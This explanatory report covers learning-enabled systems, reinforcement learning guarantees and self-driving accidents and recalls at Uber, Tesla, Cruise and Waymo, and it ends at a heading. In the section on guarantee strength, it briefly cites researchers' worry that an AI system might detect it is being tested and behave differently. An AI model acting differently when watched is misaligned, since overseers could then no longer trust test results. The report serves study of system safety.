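# Accidents with learning-enabled systems, and why agents trained by reinforcement learning come with weak guarantees

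## What is a learning-enabled system, and what would a guarantee about it say?

A learning-enabled system is a machine or program whose behaviour depends on at least one component trained from data, rather than only on rules written by hand. Robotaxis are the best-known example, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, also names systems in medicine, criminal justice and finance. Several robotaxis have crashed or broken basic traffic rules in public. The guarantees their makers could have given beforehand depend on which parts of the vehicle learned their behaviour and on what kind of statement a guarantee is.

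The definition of "learning-enabled" is deliberately broad. The *Assured Autonomy* programme page from DARPA, the US defence research agency, applies the term to any component whose behaviour rests on knowledge acquired through a learning process. This includes both an image classifier trained on labelled photographs and a controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error for reward. A car can therefore be learning-enabled without using RL. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write that engineers use learned components in dangerous settings because nobody can program the function by hand and because a trained model can also perform well on data outside its training set.

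### Which parts of a self-driving car learn

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, within set limits, without a human driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, which is a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

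Engineers almost always train the perception module, because hand-written rules for finding a pedestrian in an image work badly. They often train the prediction module too. Planning may be learned, hand-written or a mixture, such as a network that proposes paths and hand-written rules that discard some of them. Engineers usually write the control layer by hand from equations of vehicle motion, along with fixed limits such as a top speed.

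The alternative is an end-to-end design, in which one network turns sensor data into a steering angle or torque. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) found the modular design more common in industry and government, and easier for people to interpret because each part has a known job. The balance has since shifted toward end-to-end designs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, head of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, warned about competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. Waymo has a commercial stake in that warning, since a shortcut would erase its lead of more than 15 years.

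Waymo's vehicles are far from the classical chain. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one learned foundation model that underlies the Driver, the Simulator in which the Driver is trained and tested, and the Critic that evaluates the driving. An error in the shared model could in principle affect both the driving and its evaluation. Waymo (2026) adds that a separate validation layer in the car monitors every trajectory the Driver proposes, and that this layer is also AI-based.

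Good scores for the separate parts do not guarantee that the whole vehicle behaves well. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information about uncertainty can be lost between components. For example, a perception module may be only 60% confident that a shape is a pedestrian. If it sends the planner only the label "pedestrian", or no label, the planner will act as if a pedestrian were certainly there, or certainly not there. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover the whole vehicle, either directly or through an explanation of how guarantees about the parts combine.

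### How reinforcement learning works

In a simplified example, a car is behind a stopped school bus with flashing red lights. The car can wait or pass, and the requirement is that it never passes while the lights are flashing. The example leaves out steering, oncoming traffic, pedestrians and nearly everything else about driving, but real robotaxis have failed in this situation.

In RL, as Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, people specify the outcome they are after and leave open how the agent should act to reach it. The agent here is the car's decision-making software. Its situation has these elements:

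- A **state**, written s, describes the situation at one moment, such as "behind the bus, lights flashing" or "past the bus".
- An **action**, a, is one of the options open to the agent: wait or pass.
- The **transition probability** P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step. If the car waits, there is some chance that the lights go off within the next second.
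- The **reward function** R(s, a) gives each step a number. Designers might award points for progress along the route and subtract points for passing the bus.
- The **policy**, π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network.

The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor (explained below), make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. This assumes that the designers included enough information in each state. For example, if bus drivers tend to switch off the lights after half a minute, the state must include how long the lights have been flashing, not just that they are flashing.

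Training is a loop. The agent observes the state, the policy picks an action, the environment (often a simulator) moves to a new state, and a reward comes back. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Over many repetitions the algorithm searches for the policy with the largest value of

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

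J(π) is the overall score of policy π. The subscripts count time steps, so s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, and s₁ and a₁ are the next. The sum in the brackets is the discounted return, which is the total reward of one run with later rewards counting for less. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all possible runs under this policy, each weighted by its probability.

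The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024), a γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no end, provided that the rewards are bounded, and favours early rewards over late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. γ also determines how far ahead consequences matter. Murphy calculates that with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A collision ten seconds away would then count for less than 1% of its full penalty.

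Two further simplifications matter for guarantees. A real car receives camera images rather than the state itself, and the same image can fit different situations, such as a bus with its lights off and a bus whose lights the sun has washed out. Murphy notes that computing the best policy exactly under such partial observation is intractable, so engineers approximate it. The other simplification is about which states the agent visits. Ellis and colleagues contrast exact RL, which keeps a table of states and must visit each of them many times, with deep RL, in which a neural network generalises to states the agent never visited. Deep RL makes large problems feasible, but it also means that on the road the policy will pick actions in situations where nobody has tried it.

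### Requirement, specification, guarantee

The school-bus requirement can enter the formula for J(π) only through the reward. According to *A Framework for Logic-based Requirements to guide Safe Deep Learning*, a research grant abstract on the website of CPS-VO, a network for cyber-physical systems research, design techniques of this kind generally do not guarantee that the trained controller behaves safely.

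A requirement describes in ordinary words what people need the system to do or never do, such as "the car never passes a stopped school bus with flashing lights". A specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a machine to check. One attempt to specify the school bus requirement might be "at every moment, if a school bus within 50 metres ahead is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second with its red lights flashing, the front of the car does not move beyond the rear of the bus". Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for words like "always" and "never".

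Even this short specification misses a case. A car coming from the opposite direction reaches the rear of the bus last, so it could drive along the bus's whole length without a violation. Someone must also decide what "lights flashing" refers to. If it means the lights that the car's software has detected, a car that fails to detect them meets the specification but violates the requirement. If it means the actual lights, a checker needs information about them from a source other than the car's own perception. A car that never moves again also satisfies "never passes", so the designers must also require it to drive on when the lights go off.

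The difficulty of this translation depends on the task. Bensalem and colleagues consider it relatively easy for an image detector, because a maximum error rate is often enough. For a controller trained by RL, engineers have to turn the safety requirement into reward signals, and Bensalem and colleagues call deriving such specifications far from trivial.

A guarantee is a justified statement that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions, either always or with a stated probability. In its 2023 call for proposals, NSF required every proposal to describe its notion of safety in plain English and identify the conditions in the environment under which it would hold. The agency also warned that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible".

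### Proof, bound and track record

Guarantees vary in strength. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal proofs from upper bounds on the probability of a violation, and discusses extensive testing as the simplest kind of quantitative evidence.

A proof covers every case in a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. In the school-bus example, an engineer could list every state in which the lights flash and check that the policy picks "wait" in each one. This takes a minute with five states. If the inputs are camera images, there are too many to list, so the engineer has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, states that such proofs give strong assurance even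 in the worst case, but are hard to obtain for large systems and depend on assumptions about the environment. For example, a proof does not cover a bus half hidden by a lorry if the model has no state for one.

A bound on the probability of failure allows some violations but limits how often they occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has two detectors for flashing lights and that each misses them in at most one encounter in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors fail together in at most one encounter in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general form of this calculation, which depends on the misses being independent. If low sun blinds both detectors at the same moments, the joint rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

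Statistical evidence from use doesn't require a model of how the car works internally. If a vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That "probably" is weak, because if failures occur at random at a constant rate, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The inference also holds only within the same operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to operate), and only while other people behave as before. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this behavior could change if human drivers get used to automated cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

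Safety engineers have a standard measure that makes this dependence visible, the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Bensalem and colleagues write it for a neural network that classifies inputs as

pfd = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here x is an input, N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that x occurs in use, and Σₓ sums over all inputs. Only N depends on the network. Suppose a network misses flashing lights in 1% of encounters with low sun and never otherwise. If low sun accounts for 1% of encounters in summer and 10% in winter, the failure probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 without any change to the network.

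Researchers disagree about how strong a guarantee to aim for. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection, and they propose statistical guarantees with rigorous rules for extending them from components to the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect testing to fall short as AI systems grow more capable, partly because a system might detect that it is being tested, and they want guarantees relative to an explicit model of the world. The worry about detecting tests has little bearing on a car behind a bus, but they also point out that conditions drift over time, which does affect cars. Drift is a problem for proofs too, since the model of the world can go out of date.

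### Accidents, and the engineering response

AI safety research uses the word "accident" more narrowly than everyday speech, in which any car crash is an accident, whatever its cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems when people specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash is an accident only in the everyday sense.

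Amodei and colleagues sorted the problem by where things go wrong. Their example was an office-cleaning robot, but the same categories apply to the school bus. The designers may write the wrong objective, such as a reward for short journeys that doesn't mention buses. They may know how to judge the behaviour correctly but find it too expensive to do often, as when human reviewers can recognise an illegal pass but watch only a few of the drives. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, either because the agent tries passing to learn what happens or because it trains where school buses look different from those it later meets.

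Engineers of vehicles and aircraft came to the same worry through certification. DARPA set up its Assured Autonomy programme because common machine learning techniques lacked the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness, and existing assurance methods assumed that a system stops learning once it is deployed. Under the programme's approach, called "continual assurance", engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then monitor and re-evaluate it as the system and its environment change.

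DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports the first results after 18 months of research. On a small test aircraft, tools from the University of California, Berkeley and its partners detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. HRL Laboratories, working with an army vehicle, combined computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of the learned components with a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from those models. The proofs apply to the real system only if it matches the models, and the monitor checks that assumption. DARPA, which sponsored these demonstrations, gave no failure rates, and the programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before real-world deployment.

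NSF's 2023 programme, run with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, brought the two lines of thought together. Its engineering call for proposals lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among undesirable behaviours, which is the 2016 concern about wrong objectives. NSF later announced $10.9 million for the research. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still judged assurance practice too fragmented to support guarantees about whole systems.

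## What went wrong in the Uber, Tesla and Cruise crashes?

Two of the best-documented accidents with self-driving cars are Uber's in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and Cruise's in San Francisco in 2023. Investigators published second-by-second records of both, which show what the software perceived, what it decided and which requirement its designers had left out. Tesla's crashes are harder to interpret because its cars assist a human driver who remains responsible, and investigators first have to establish whether the driver or the software was in control.

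### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It was travelling at close to the 45 mph speed limit on a dry road with street lighting. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

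The sensors found her early. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked an object at her position until the crash. It never classified that object as a pedestrian, and its label for the object kept changing. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
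|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
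| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The hold ends; an alarm sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
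| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The changing label mattered because the software predicted an object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its earlier positions, which engineers call its tracking history. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was given the goal of driving along it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. The woman was walking across the road from the car's left to its right, and her successive positions would have shown this under any label, but after each change the software started again from a single position, which could not show that she was moving.

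Even a correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's designers had not given pedestrians outside crosswalks a goal of crossing the road. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed velocity, and only while it detected them continuously and labelled them correctly. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to give way to vehicles, but it also requires drivers to take care not to hit "any pedestrian on any roadway". The software's design did not fully account for that second requirement. The gap was foreseeable, since Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

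The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had been concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator received no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake to its limit only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

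Besides the one-second hold, the car had a limit on how quickly its braking could build up. Deceleration could grow by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time that remained. Within its own limits the car could no longer have stopped in time, although it could have hit her at a lower speed. After the crash Uber removed the hold, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20, which allows full braking in about a third of a second.

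Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

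The remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash.

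The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited as further factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

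Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and treated crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber repaired the known fault, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle unusual situations that nobody had yet met, because the engineers already knew about this one.

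### Tesla and the attention of drivers

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, accelerate and brake, but they aren't automated driving systems as this report has used the term so far. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines such systems as Level 2, meaning that the driver remains fully responsible for driving. Safety depends on the driver watching the road and on the car detecting when the driver stops watching.

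The second requirement has concerned federal investigators for a decade. In its Tempe report, the NTSB cited two earlier crashes of Level 2 Teslas, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In both cases, the probable cause included an inattentive driver who relied too much on the automation. After Williston, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention and to alert them when they aren't.

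The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can pursue recalls, and it had been investigating Autopilot since 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's checks on the driver might not be enough to prevent misuse of its steering feature. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and controls. In April 2024, after more crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

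Regulators and car experts also complained that the newer software's name, "Full Self-Driving", was misleading because users must always be ready to take over, and Tesla later added the word "Supervised" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune counted 46 special NHTSA crash investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology over the past decade. More than a dozen of these crashes killed at least one person. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* explains that investigators suspected someone was using a driver-assistance system in these crashes, so the number is not a count of software failures. In March 2026 NHTSA also escalated a separate investigation covering 3.2 million Tesla vehicles.

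On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at high speed, broke through the front of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that a driver-assistance feature had been engaged, and Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. But within days Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote in a post quoted by TTNews (2026) that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

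Data from the car support Elluswamy on that point. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (15 July 2026), found that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, and it went straight on where the street ended at a junction and drivers must turn right. Shepardson wrote for Reuters that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. Prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

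The software was therefore engaged but not in full control, because the driver was setting the speed. The preliminary report does not establish whether the software was still steering when the car reached the junction, nor does it determine the probable cause. NHTSA is investigating the crash separately. On the present evidence, the Katy crash is a poor example of a learned system failing.

The crash does raise the question of whether a car should accept full acceleration on a short residential street that ends at a house. Letting the driver override the software at any moment protects people against the software's mistakes, but it also means the software can't stop a driver who presses the wrong pedal. The NTSB has not determined why this driver pressed the accelerator. A guarantee about how the software drives would not apply to this crash unless it also covered what happens during an override.

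### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco with no one in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023 one of its cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and drew lessons for safety engineering, which neither investigation had addressed.

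The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, carried her for more than a second and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. She landed about 21 feet in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph. It sped up to 19.1 mph, began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

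The car started moving again a twentieth of a second later because of software that Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) calls the collision detection subsystem. After a collision, this subsystem determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed.

The subsystem classified this collision as a side impact, although the woman had been in front of the car. Exponent traced the error to inaccurate tracking of her position. The software had stopped tracking her steadily after the Nissan hit her, and Koopman adds that just before the impact the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors. After a side impact, the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, so even with the wrong classification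 it should have stayed still. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software treated the car as not yet in an acceptable place to stop.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped early only because her body obstructed its movement and a wheel slipped. The software detected the difference in wheel speeds and switched to a degraded mode that ended the manoeuvre. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who could send the car guidance, connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

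The software lacked a requirement that, after hitting something that may be a person, the car stay still until it is clear where that person is. It could have applied this rule without recognising the woman, because the car treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Cruise had instead designed its cars to clear the road after a collision. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have motivated this choice. The industry calls the state that such a manoeuvre aims for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the standard defining this term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

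Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, while Koopman argues that the car had time to avoid her. According to Exponent's figures, the car had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid contact. She landed at that moment, so a car that waited for her to appear in its lane would have needed to react instantly. But the Nissan had struck her about two seconds earlier, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. Even before that, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it compared each path only with the car's own route, not with the other path. Koopman's argument is therefore strong only if it counts the time before she landed.

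Koopman also criticises how the car approached the crosswalk. While the woman was in its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary, and the extra speed left less time to respond to anything unexpected. Other reports suggest that the problem was not isolated. An NHTSA document on its investigation of Cruise lists two reports of crashes with pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

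On 2 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall of the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the same situation. The company estimated that without the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its whole fleet had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed this fault.

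### What Cruise told its regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that by the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day Cruise representatives met several agencies and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event. They discussed the dragging with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, which saw the full video. They did not bring it up with NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), because they assumed the video would make it clear. In three of the day's other meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it had to send NHTSA after one day and after ten days. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

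Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion calls for some caution, because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, also pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

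In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November, under an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The commercial damage was much greater. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

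### Were these failures of supervision rather than software?

A sceptic could object that these cases are about careless people and badly run companies, and so reveal little about learned software. The available evidence on Katy supports this objection. So does the NTSB's statement of probable cause for Tempe, and the way Uber ran its tests strengthens it. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, half of whom Uber dismissed, so the company had reason to expect the problem.

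In the same report, the NTSB concluded that Uber had not managed the risk from its software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. It also concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous, and that switching off Volvo's emergency braking had removed a layer of protection. Uber's simulation suggests that, with its later changes, the car would have stopped even if the operator had kept looking at her phone.

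Uber's engineers accepted a one-second delay in emergencies because they expected an attentive operator to act. Any guarantee of safety therefore depended on the assumption that the operator was paying attention, which was false for about a third of the time the car was moving on this trip. Better software would not have made this assumption safer. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse at it as failures become rarer. A test driver is therefore likely to be least attentive in a system that has worked well for a long time.

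For Cruise, the objection explains the aftermath better than the crash. A poor safety culture can account for what the company left out of its reports to regulators. But the car had no operator to blame for the crash, and the remote staff connected only after it had begun to drag the woman. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. That criticism is aimed at management, but it depends on the judgement that the software could not yet drive safely on its own.

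These cases call for caution as evidence about learned components, mainly because much of the faulty behaviour came from decisions that engineers made by hand. Uber's perception system produced the unstable labels, but engineers had decided to discard the tracking history whenever an object's label changed, to leave out jaywalking and to delay the brakes. At Cruise, a learned model predicted the woman's movements before the crash, but the decision to pull over came from a programmed response and a map error. For these faults, how either company trained its models matters less than the rules around the models.

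The cars did not malfunction in the ordinary sense either. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. Koopman classifies the Cruise case as what safety engineers call a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as designed, but the design is inadequate for a situation that arises. Checking such a system against its specification would not reveal the problem if the specification has the same gap. For example, a correct proof that Uber's software always waited one second before emergency braking would not have shown that the delay was safe.

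The system at fault in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes was a fixed rule written by engineers, with no learned component, although people often cite those crashes alongside these cases. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed each aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The safeguards resembled those in Tempe, since Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and counteract it within seconds. The crashes are therefore relevant to how much designers may rely on one sensor or on a quick human response.

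## What did the robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 reveal?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls of its robotaxi software, and Avride, a smaller company, filed one. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. In the Tempe and San Francisco accidents, the software had lost track of a person, but in some of the Waymo cases it detected the hazard and the car still drove on. The recalls are therefore better evidence than those accidents of how a driving system weighs one goal against another.

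Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it carries out a recall of this kind by changing the software or the operating rules itself, without sending cars to a garage. It describes the defect, the chronology and the remedy to NHTSA on a standard form. These reports are short and written from the manufacturer's point of view. In the reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo left the cause field blank and explained the faults only in its description of the defect.

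### School buses and the rule against blocking them

The first investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), opened on 17 October 2025 after media reports about a car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's request for information to Waymo, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, turned left around it and passed its stop arm.

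Waymo explained the wider problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. Its system already had features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and these features had not caused the problem before. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a new version of the software that changed how it predicted what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September the release was in broad use. With the new predictions, the software of a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

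An example with invented numbers, far simpler than Waymo's software, shows how a new prediction can have this effect. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 10 points to blocking a priority vehicle and 8 points to driving past a school bus with active signals, then chooses the action with the lower expected penalty. The expected penalty for waiting is 10 × p, where p is the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If the predictor gives p = 0.2, the expected penalty for waiting is 2 points and the car waits. If a new predictor gives p = 0.9 in the same scene, the expected penalty is 9 points and the car drives on, although the two assigned penalties haven't changed. They were in the wrong order from the start, because blocking a bus carried a larger penalty than passing one illegally, but this didn't affect the car's choice while p stayed below 0.8.

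In this model, the fault appears only when the planner and the new predictor work together. Testing the planner with the old predictions would not have revealed it, and testing the new predictor alone might not have either, if the test measured only average accuracy. Waymo's report does not explain why its pre-release tests missed the behaviour.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation. In October, engineers analysing a rise in the rate of such events identified the behaviour and wrote a correction. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing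 eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November.

With the remedy, the software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus with active signals. In the invented example, this amounts to raising the penalty for passing above 10 points, so that the car would stay still whatever the value of p. Waymo also improved how its cars behave around school buses in other ways.

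The Austin school district had meanwhile documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps show how much danger the fault added, but not whether the cars met the legal requirement, which allows no illegal passes. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it called its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

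### The school-bus incidents after the fix

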